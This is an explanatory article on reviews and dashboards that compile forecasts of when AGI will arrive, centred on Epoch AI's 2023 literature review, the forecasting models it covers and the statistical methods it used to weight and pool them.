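# Reviews and dashboards that compile forecasts of when AGI will arrive

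## What is a compilation of AGI forecasts, and what goes into one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as humans across most tasks. Since the 1950s, researchers, company heads and journalists have published forecasts of when it will arrive, and for well over a decade others have collected these forecasts for comparison. These compilations include literature reviews, dashboards, and trackers that follow named forecasters over time. The two best known are a 2023 literature review by the research group Epoch AI and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

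Compilations of AGI forecasts are needed because no single profession can reliably predict when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours found "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already argued in *AI Timelines* (2021) that the question spans AI, neuroscience, growth economics and the history of technology, and that no job or credential covers them all. He particularly objected to asking only AI researchers, which he compared to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers know part of the picture, but forecasting a technology takes different skills from building it.

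Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, came at the problem from the psychology of expertise. Experts tend to do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback. Someone who predicts AGI does it once or twice and learns nothing about the result until AGI arrives or the date passes, perhaps decades later. (One of the paper's empirical findings later collapsed because of a data error, which comes up below. The argument about feedback doesn't depend on it.)

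Another reason to compile forecasts is to convert them to a common form so that they can be compared. One person says "within twenty years", another gives a range, a survey team publishes the year at which the odds reach 50%, and a website displays a full probability curve.

### AGI, TAI and HLMI

Two other terms often appear alongside AGI. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the economy or society would be comparable to the largest past transitions, such as the industrial revolution. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines it as existing once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told respondents to ignore jobs that inherently require a human, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Compilers often treat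 AGI, TAI and HLMI as close in meaning, though their definitions differ, sometimes by a lot. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* presents AGI and TAI as two names for one threshold.

### How to read a forecast

Take an invented forecaster who writes down these numbers at the start of 2025:

| By the end of | Probability that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% |
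| 2100 | 90% |

Plotting the points and joining them gives an arrival curve, which shows the probability that AGI has arrived by each year. F(t) is the height of the curve at the end of year t, so F(2030) = 0.25. The median date is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, here 2040. The 10% date is 2027 and the 90% date is 2100, and the 73-year gap between them shows how unsure the forecaster is.

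A journalist could report this forecast as "a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2030" or as "AGI expected around 2040". Both headlines describe points on the same curve, although they sound like the views of two people who disagree. The median alone doesn't determine the chance of AGI arriving earlier. Someone else with a median of 2040 might give only a 2% chance of AGI by 2030, which is a very different forecast for anyone planning for the next five years.

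Subtraction gives the chance of arrival within a window: F(2040) − F(2030) = 0.25, so the forecaster sees a 25% chance that AGI arrives in the 2030s. An old forecast must also be adjusted for the years that have passed without AGI. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the forecaster has to discard the 25% assigned to the years up to then and rescale the remaining 75%. The chance of AGI by 2040 becomes 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, and the median moves from 2040 to about 2052 (if the curve is straight between 2040 and 2065). The median can therefore move more than a decade later because the early dates have passed, without any new argument for slow progress.

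Forecasts can depend on conditions that headlines leave out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These dates assume that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying the probabilities lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to roughly 40% and moves the 50% date to the later 2050s. This adjustment is rough because the two medians need not come from the same person, but it is closer to what a reader wants to know than "AGI by 2050".

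### Four kinds of source

Surveys of AI researchers go back at least to 1972. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. Half of the participants named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave their probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team fitted a gamma distribution (a standard shape for waiting times) to each person's three points and averaged the resulting 1,714 curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, though individual respondents may not have named that year. Katja Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions were nearly identical in the first three rounds, so compilers can also use the survey to track changes in opinion.

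Forecasting platforms and prediction markets collect forecasts continuously. On a platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast on a question with written criteria, and the site publishes the combined result. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as a probability. 80,000 Hours reports that in December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave an average 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031, on a question with more than 1,000 responses.

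Compilations also include quantitative models, which calculate a date from stated assumptions. The most influential is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model of 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using biological comparisons such as the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime or the total that evolution performed in producing the brain. These anchors range from about 10^24 to 10^52 operations. She weighted them, then projected when cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make each amount affordable. Epoch AI lists the model's median as 2052, while Karnofsky rounds it to "~50%" by 2055.

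Cotra's model uses the inside view, which means it works from the details of the case. An outside-view model starts from base rates, such as how often ambitious research programmes have succeeded after a given number of years.

The last kind is a statement by a named person. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, and a compiler can plot those figures directly. Most public statements are much less precise. According to 80,000 Hours, the heads of AI companies were saying in early 2025 that AGI would arrive in two to five years, and the compiler has to decide what probability "would arrive" stands for.

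Epoch AI divides the same material into two groups. Model-based forecasts come from an explicit calculation. Judgment-based forecasts, which include those from surveys, forecasting platforms and individuals, come from people who weigh any evidence they choose, including the models. Someone who gives a date after reading Cotra's report has already taken it into account, so combining that date with the report's own forecast counts the report twice.

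### Three forms of compilation

A compiler can combine several forecasts into a single answer. In 2023, Epoch AI put each forecast into the same format, asked its own staff how much they trusted each one, and calculated weighted averages. The result is a combined curve on which a reader can look up any year. This required a good deal of conversion, because few of the original forecasters had given every value the format called for.

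Other compilers weigh the sources in prose. 80,000 Hours reviews five groups of forecasters, lists the flaws of each, and then gives its overall judgment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a more recent review of this kind, reports that markets and computing-based models point to the 2030s while the researcher survey points to 2047, and it looks for the reasons they disagree. Prose works better for forecasts that don't fit in a table, but it makes the weight given to each source hard to check because there is no calculation for readers to repeat.

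Dashboards and trackers stay current but leave out most of the argument. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the views of 15 forecasters, most of them individuals, from about 2023 to April 2026, with a median and an approximate range for each. It applies one definition to all of them, that most purely cognitive labour "is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans", though the author admits this is a stretch for some of the forecasters. A chart like this shows clearly who has changed their forecast and in which direction. Its weakness is that it mostly covers people who forecast habitually, because most famous people in AI never give a precise forecast, let alone update one.

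### Compilations before 2023

The early compilers worked mainly with loose public remarks. Armstrong and Sotala had a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which concerned dates. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, the 50% year from a probability statement, and the median member's prediction for a group. If someone had predicted only partial or only superhuman AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

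The predictions varied widely, with gaps of fifty years common. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, which lends some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. There was little support for another joke, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which the predictor's lifespan could be estimated, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

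The paper's most quotable finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was the one that turned out to be unsupported. Grace explained in AI Impacts' 2016 *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column labelled "expert authority", which recorded how someone had reached a prediction, not who they were. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Both authors accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by occupation, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers'. The data are too thin to put much weight on the percentages, but they no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference.

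The same data show how much the median can depend on the compiler's conversion rule. To make its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and added a few missing ones, leaving 65 predictions. Under Armstrong's midpoint rule, the median prediction in the cleaned set is 2030. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year at which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and got a median of 2037. A prediction that AI will come "within about 100 years" is recorded as 50 years away under Armstrong's rule and 100 years away under AI Impacts' rule. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer predictions in public give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys, presumably because people with exciting views are more eager to share them.

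Surveys had a compilation of their own by January 2015. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) grew over the following nine years to cover 20 of them, the earliest from 1972. Some of its rows:

| Year | Survey | Respondents | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AGI-09 conference | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2011 | FHI Winter Intelligence | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
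| 2018 | Gruetzemacher | 164 | 2046 | 2074 | 2117 |
| 2019 | GovAI | 296 | 2039 | 2059 | 2119 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |

The medians come from different populations, so the column doesn't show one group changing its mind. The 2009 respondents were at a conference for people trying to build AGI, while the 2019 and 2022 respondents had published at general machine-learning conferences. The questions also differed. At AGI-09, the target was a machine that passes the Turing test.

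For one survey in the collection, the economist Robin Hanson asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human level in the past 20 years. Around half of the answers fell between 5% and 10%, which at a constant pace implies 200 years or more for the whole distance. This outside-view estimate is far later than nearly all the others in the table.

Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, wrote an early prose review of surveys, individual predictions and extrapolations of computing power. He answered the title question with "Very little" and gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years until AGI arrives. He also found that about 70% of the individual predictions came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A chart of these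 predictions can therefore look like a broader sample than it is.

Muehlhauser's review and the AI Impacts collection also report different results for the same survey, a 2013 poll of the most-cited living AI scientists. Muehlhauser gives the median answers for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates as 2024, 2050 and 2070, while AI Impacts lists 2022, 2040 and 2075. The most likely explanation is a copying error, but the 50% dates differ by ten years, and a reader who saw only one of the two compilations would have no way of noticing the discrepancy.

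AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) sorted predictions into surveys, public statements and written analyses, and did not yet have a heading for forecasting platforms. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) included only analyses that made a claim about the date and gave substantial reasoning for it.

Karnofsky then put a survey and several models into one table in 2021. The survey implied about a 50% chance by 2060 and Cotra's model about 50% by 2055, while an outside-view model by Tom Davidson gave 13% by 2060. Karnofsky read the underlying reports, several of which his organisation had produced, and settled on a forecast close to the survey's rather than averaging the results.

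## What did Epoch AI's 2023 review gather, and what did it find?

Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, compared ten forecasts, five from models and five from human judgment. Epoch AI published the review on 17 January 2023, seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and nine of the ten forecasts predate that release. The forecasts reflect what people believed in 2022 and early 2023, and some of the models are older.

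Epoch AI's 2023 review was meant to collect the influential forecasts in one place, with enough detail about each method for readers to judge it. It was also meant to summarize every forecast with the same few numbers and report how much Epoch AI's staff trusted each one. The review covered forecasts that came with a detailed explanation and fitted easily into a table of probabilities, so it left out some well-known ones.

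The split between models and judgments follows an idea from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is what someone believes before looking at a body of evidence and a posterior is what they believe afterwards. Epoch AI says the two groups "roughly correspond" to forming a prior and forming a posterior, so a reader can start from a model and then adjust for whatever it omits. This description fits Davidson's model, which he presents as a prior. It fits Cotra's less well, because that model already includes a good deal of evidence about computer prices and algorithms, and a reader who adjusts it for recent AI progress may count some of that evidence twice.

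### Models that work from the details

In Cotra's biological anchors model, computation is the main bottleneck, so the date transformative AI arrives depends on when an AI project could afford to train it. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she set the threshold for "transformative" at a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

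The first step is to estimate how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and wrote down six hypotheses about what it took to "train" one. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* gives her central estimates and weights:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations | Weight |
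|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network with the brain's processing power and quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, and as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
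| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low. For scale, Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train its language model PaLM in 2022.

The "horizon" is the amount of data a system must process before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. Epoch AI's explainer measures this in subjective seconds, the time a person would need to process the same data. The short-horizon anchor starts at one subjective second, and the long-horizon anchor goes up to a billion, which is about 32 years. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her model.

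The second step is to work out when each amount of computation becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years. She also assumed that, from 2025, the largest training budget doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest country. While all three trends last, the affordable amount grows tenfold roughly every two and a half years. The amounts for the short and long horizons are five tenfold increases apart, so choosing between them moves the date by about 13 years, or more once prices and budgets level off.

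Combining the two steps gives a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the model's probability of an early arrival was too high because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought its long-run probability was too low, since researchers would probably find routes that don't depend on scaling up 2020 algorithms.

The answer also depends heavily on who chooses the inputs. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* used inputs from superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. With their numbers, the model gives about a 20% chance that the computation is affordable by 2050, compared with 46% with Cotra's. Her weakest input was algorithmic progress, on which she had spent the least time. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual rate of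 progress at 200% a year, compared with the 30% she assumed.

The other inside-view model concerns whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it as software. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) assumed that emulation requires enough computing power, a project with the money to buy it, a good enough scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. He couldn't predict any of these with confidence, so he had a computer draw values at random from ranges he found plausible. For instance, the budget could be anywhere from a million to a billion dollars, and serious work on scanning would begin within 30 years and take about a decade.

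Sandberg ran 100,000 of these scenarios. In each one, emulation arrives when the last requirement is met. That requirement was hardware in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Half of the successful runs reach emulation before 2064, the median that Epoch AI lists. In 20% of all runs, computers never become powerful enough. Counting those as failures moves the 50% date to the early 2070s. When Sandberg used an older set of data on computing power per dollar, the median among successful runs fell to 2059, but 51% of runs failed, so the chance of emulation never reached 50%. A reader who sees only the median would think the older data made emulation more likely.

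In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson mainly objected that Sandberg's curve makes the cost of computing hit an absolute floor by about 2040. A later version of Sandberg's paper also tries a curve without a floor, and Sandberg reports that the alternatives don't change his conclusions drastically.

AI can become transformative without brain emulation, so Epoch AI suggests treating this model's forecast as something like a latest date, in case machine learning stalls. Even that reading seems generous, because a fifth to a half of the model's runs fail.

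### Models that work from base rates

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began at a meeting at Dartmouth College. Each year this person hears how much labour and computing power went into AI research, and that AGI hasn't arrived. Davidson asked what probability they should give to AGI by 2036, defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

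A simple way to answer is Laplace's rule of succession. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at the outset that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). AI research had 64 failed years behind it by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years up to the end of 2036 is

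65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

which leaves a chance of about 20% that AGI arrives by 2036.

Davidson thought this was far too high. By the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within one year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. He replaced the rule with a more general one. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, the chance after n failures is

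1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of "virtual successes". The higher v is, the more slowly failures lower the initial probability. Laplace's rule is the special case with N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson kept v at 1 and chose 300 as his central value for N. The chance for 2021 then falls to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 4%.

Nearly all the pessimism in that 4% comes from the choice of N, because 64 years of failure only reduce the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a much lower probability can't justify it by pointing out that AI researchers have failed so far. They must have thought from the start that AGI would take many centuries. (Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives the first-trial probability as 4%. This looks like a slip, since 4% is the result for 2036 and the input is 1/300.)

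Davidson chose N by looking at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build. He listed 11 of these, with a median completion time of 75 years. He called all his arguments for N "fairly weak" and favoured a range from 100 to 1,000.

A trial can also be defined as a 1% increase in total research effort, which raises the central estimate for 2036 to 8%, or as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system, which raises it to 15%. The estimates are higher because both quantities were growing fast, so many trials would fit into the period. Davidson gave the calendar-year version and these two an initial weight of 30% each, and gave the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. The combined estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With his low and high settings, the 2036 estimate is 1% and 18% respectively.

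By design, the model excludes how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. Davidson listed this omission among the model's weaknesses, since some people consider that evidence the most important.

The insights-based model, from a research group called the Median Group, extrapolates from the pace of past discoveries. The group listed discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, a neural network design from the 1990s, and fitted a straight line to their cumulative number since 1945. The user then estimates what share of the necessary discoveries the field has already made, and the forecast date is very sensitive to this estimate. If researchers made half of the necessary discoveries between 1945 and 2022, the rest will take until about 2099 at the same pace. If they made a tenth, the rest will take until about 2715. Epoch AI lists a median after the year 3000 and a 15% chance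 by 2100. It notes that later discoveries may come more slowly than the straight line implies if the easy ones came first, or faster if the research effort grows.

The phase transitions model uses Hanson's division of world economic history into foraging, farming and industry, each with much faster growth than the last. World output doubled about nine times during the foraging phase and seven or eight times during the farming phase, and it has doubled about ten times since the industrial phase began. The model uses these counts to estimate how many more doublings will pass before the next jump in growth, then assigns a 65% chance that AI will cause it. If each doubling carries a 10% chance of a jump, the median time until the next jump is about seven doublings, or 140 years at 20 years per doubling.

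The result depends on which distribution the modeller assumes, because a heavier-tailed distribution allows much longer waits. Two completed phases are far too few to show which distribution is right. Epoch AI lists an 8% chance by 2050 and 21% by 2100. These figures are close to Davidson's, though the two methods have little in common except that neither uses details about AI.

### Forecasts from human judgment

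Epoch AI used the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey to represent AI researchers. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 (17%) replied, and Epoch AI warns that people who expect AGI soon may have been more willing to answer. The median is 2059. AI Impacts' own collection of surveys gives almost the same median for this round but lists 461 respondents, presumably those who answered the HLMI question. It also puts the 90% date at 2288, while Epoch AI puts it at 2148. The two probably summarised the answers differently, and the 140-year gap is a good reason not to rely on any 90% date.

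Epoch AI took its Metaculus numbers on 11 October 2022, when 314 people had forecast the date of AGI on the site. Their combined median was 2039, and they gave AGI a 29% chance of arriving by 2030, the highest of the ten. Metaculus forecasters have done well on questions that have since been resolved, but that is little evidence of how well they forecast AI decades ahead.

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. At Epoch AI's request, eight members made new forecasts, and the team met to discuss them on 21 January 2023, four days after the review came out. Epoch AI then replaced the older figures. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as arriving when a system could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to identify the machine. The human participants are more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts.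 To pass, the machine must be rated more human than at least a third of them by at least half of the judges. The forecasters treated this definition as a guide and didn't worry about edge cases.

The eight medians ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. In its previous public forecast, Samotsvety had given AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. Going from about one in three to better than even in a few months is a large change, though Samotsvety describes its earlier figures as "a bit lower". Members had spent more time on the question and had used the latest AI systems. They had also moved from base-rate methods such as Davidson's towards imagining AI progress year by year, including the effects of a war over Taiwan. They caution that their track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year.

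Epoch AI's figures for Samotsvety differ from the team's own because Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to each forecaster's answers and combined the curves. This moved the median only from 2041 to 2043, but it raised the probability of AGI by 2100 from 81% to 89%, which is higher than six of the eight forecasters had given. The increase is probably partly because two forecasters reserved 10% to 20% for AGI never arriving, mainly because of a catastrophe, while gamma curves always climb to 100% eventually.

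The other two judgments come from individuals. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She still reasoned from her biological anchors model, but moved her median from 2050 to 2040 because she had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, found it more plausible that training with quick feedback would be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected. Her stated figures stop at 2050, so the 97% that Epoch AI lists for 2100 presumably comes from a fitted curve.

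Karnofsky's forecast is about AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, part of a series on his blog Cold Takes, he calls Cotra's model the forecast he finds most informative, so it strongly influences his own. Epoch AI had the most trouble with his numbers. He had said "more than 10%" by 2036, and Epoch AI at first fitted a curve as if he had said exactly 10%. After a reader objected, it dropped that point and used only his figures for 2060 and 2100. The new curve gives a 24% chance by 2030. This is consistent with "more than 10% by 2036", but someone who believed it would be unlikely to describe their view that way. Epoch AI warns that the curve probably misses important parts of what Karnofsky believes.

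### The ten forecasts side by side

Epoch AI put the figures into one table, which in shortened form looks like this:

| Forecast | Type | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Model, inside view | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation (Sandberg) | Model, inside view | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors (Davidson) | Model, outside view | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
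| Phase transitions | Model, outside view | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Insights-based model | Model, outside view | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| AI Impacts survey | Judgment | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Metaculus | Judgment | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | Judgment | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Cotra, personal | Judgment | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | Judgment | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |

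The inside-view models give earlier dates than the outside-view ones. Their medians are 2052 and 2064, while none of the outside-view models gives more than a 21% chance of AGI by 2100. Wynroe and colleagues attribute this difference to the tails of the distributions. The outside-view models put a lot of probability on AGI arriving several centuries from now, in futures where it needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. The inside-view models extend trends in inputs that people already understand, so they give such futures less probability.

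The judgment-based forecasts are mostly even earlier than the model-based ones. The difference is clearest in the probabilities of arrival by 2030, where the lowest judgment-based figure is 12% and the highest model-based figure is 8%. The medians overlap more. Those from Metaculus, Samotsvety and Cotra's personal forecast are 9 to 13 years earlier than the biological anchors model's median, but those from the researcher survey and Karnofsky are 7 or 8 years later.

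Epoch AI concludes that forecasters rely on a lot of information or reasoning that none of the models include. It couldn't tell whether they reject the models or accept them with different inputs, but thought most were probably reasoning from recent progress in machine learning and giving base rates little weight. The forecasters' explanations suggest that they do both. Samotsvety moved away from base rates, while Cotra kept her model and changed its inputs. Timing probably also explains some of the gap between the models and the forecasters, since Cotra built her model in 2020 and her median moved ten years earlier over the next two years.

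Wynroe and colleagues describe the review as a starting point for readers and don't endorse the conclusions of the forecasts in it. The sources define AGI or transformative AI differently, so the forecasts don't all refer to the same event. Many entries are interpolated from the few points a source gave, and Wynroe and colleagues expect some of them to misrepresent what the forecasters believed. Some Epoch staff gave inside-view and outside-view models equal weight and others preferred the inside view, but the staff as a whole trusted Cotra's model and Samotsvety's forecast most.

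Apart from replacing the Samotsvety figures, Epoch AI has not updated the forecasts. It hoped to revisit the review, but in August 2026 the published version still had no forecasts newer than early 2023. Since the review, Epoch AI has built GATE, a model that, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), estimates training requirements by Cotra's method and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. It has also released *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast discussion. Neither updates the review's comparison of forecasts.

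## How did Epoch AI turn ten forecasts into two combined curves?

Eight Epoch AI staff members weighted each forecast. For a model, they estimated how likely its assumptions and method were to be "essentially accurate". For a judgment-based forecast, they estimated how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated on this subject, meaning that events the forecaster calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Epoch AI rescaled these estimates into weights that added up to 1 within each group (models and judgment-based forecasts), and averaged them across the eight people.

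| Source | Average weight | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Cotra, personal | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
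| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

All eight people gave most of their weight on models to Cotra's and Davidson's combined, and they differed mainly in how they split it between the two. The brain emulation model scored low even among people who favored the inside view. Current AI progress has little to do with scanning brains, and the model's projections of computing power had not held up.

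Among the judgment-based forecasts, everyone rated Samotsvety's highly. Most of the staff knew Samotsvety and Metaculus well and trusted their forecasting, so the weights partly reflect familiarity. The survey of AI researchers, the only forecast from an opt-in survey, ranked last, and staff disagreed about the quality of its method. Staff who trusted the biological anchors model also tended to trust Cotra's personal forecast, so their preference for her approach affects both combined curves.

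Epoch AI warned against reading the weights as exact probabilities. The weights show roughly how much the team trusted each source, and a staff member's own forecast could be quite different from the weighted result.

The review left out market data, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. When Sevilla (2023) announced the review on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Literature review of TAI timelines*, Ozzie Gooen asked whether it had used any such data. Gooen had seen people argue that investors don't behave as if transformative AI were near. Sevilla replied that deriving a full probability curve from interest rates requires assumptions about economic growth after transformative AI, and that as far as he knew nobody had done it. Gooen suggested something simpler, such as an upper limit on the probability by 2030. Sevilla agreed that one could infer investors' opinion by assuming values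 for long-run growth and the chance of catastrophe.

### Fitting a curve to a few points

To average the forecasts for any year, Epoch AI needed a complete arrival curve from each source, so it fitted a gamma distribution to the few points that each one had published. The height of a gamma curve after t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

The scale θ, measured in years, stretches the curve sideways. The shape k controls how the annual chance of AGI, given that it hasn't arrived yet, changes over time. That chance stays the same if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%.

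Epoch AI took this procedure from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, and it dates back to the survey's first round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) fitted a curve to each respondent's answers by least squares. If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for three dates, the fitted curve uses the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between those probabilities and the curve. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points exactly but will usually miss a third.

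Even when a curve fits only two points and fits them exactly, it can imply probabilities the forecaster didn't give. Karnofsky's curve had to pass through 50% in 2060 and two thirds in 2100. With a constant annual chance, 50% after 40 years would mean 75% after 80. Two thirds is lower, so a gamma curve through both points must have an annual chance that starts high and declines. With 2022 as year zero, a shape of about 0.5 and a scale of about 167 years fits, and gives 24% by 2030 and 44% by 2050, the same figures that Epoch AI lists. The curve reaches 10% in 2024. The figure for 2030 is strangely high because the formula can only match Karnofsky's low probability of arrival in the late 21st century by raising the chance in the early years.

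### Two kinds of average

Epoch AI combined the models with a linear average. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that model i gives for year t, and wᵢ is its weight, the combined probability is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + w₅F₅(t)

Epoch AI reasons that each model starts from different assumptions. The probability of AGI by 2050 is then the chance that the first model's assumptions are right, times the probability of AGI by 2050 if they are, plus the same product for each of the other models. This rule is exact when one and only one set of assumptions can be right. The weights are used as the chance that each set is right, which doesn't fit well with the warning not to treat them as exact probabilities.

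A forum commenter, Daniel_Eth, pointed out that the models don't all compete in this way, because brain emulation is a separate route to transformative AI. Sevilla wasn't sure he followed, and noted that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, already implicitly cover emulation. Daniel_Eth answered that the route was still "(basically) disjunctive", meaning that either emulation or another route would be enough.

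The biological anchors model gives a 47% chance of AGI by 2050, and the emulation model gives 25%. If these were two independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or about 60%. A linear average using their weights gives 46%, so adding a second route slightly lowers the estimate. Sevilla's reply is fair for the outside-view models, which forecast AGI by any route, but it also means that the five sets of assumptions overlap and the rule is only approximate. In practice, the objection makes little difference because emulation has a weight of just 0.03.

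For the judgments, Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% becomes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the five forecasts for a given year have odds o₁ to o₅, the combined odds are

O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × o₅^w₅

and the combined probability is O/(1 + O). Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer. Epoch AI's reason for switching rules was that forecasters who have already considered everything they know aren't working from rival assumptions. Their forecasts are better seen as different people's summaries of the evidence, and it called this rule forecasting best practice for pooling them.

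There is a decent case for averaging the odds geometrically. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds also double, whatever the weights, so the group responds to evidence as one consistent person would. A linear average doesn't have this property. The geometric average also scored somewhat better than a linear one on several hundred resolved Metaculus questions, although the choice of weights made more difference than the choice of average.

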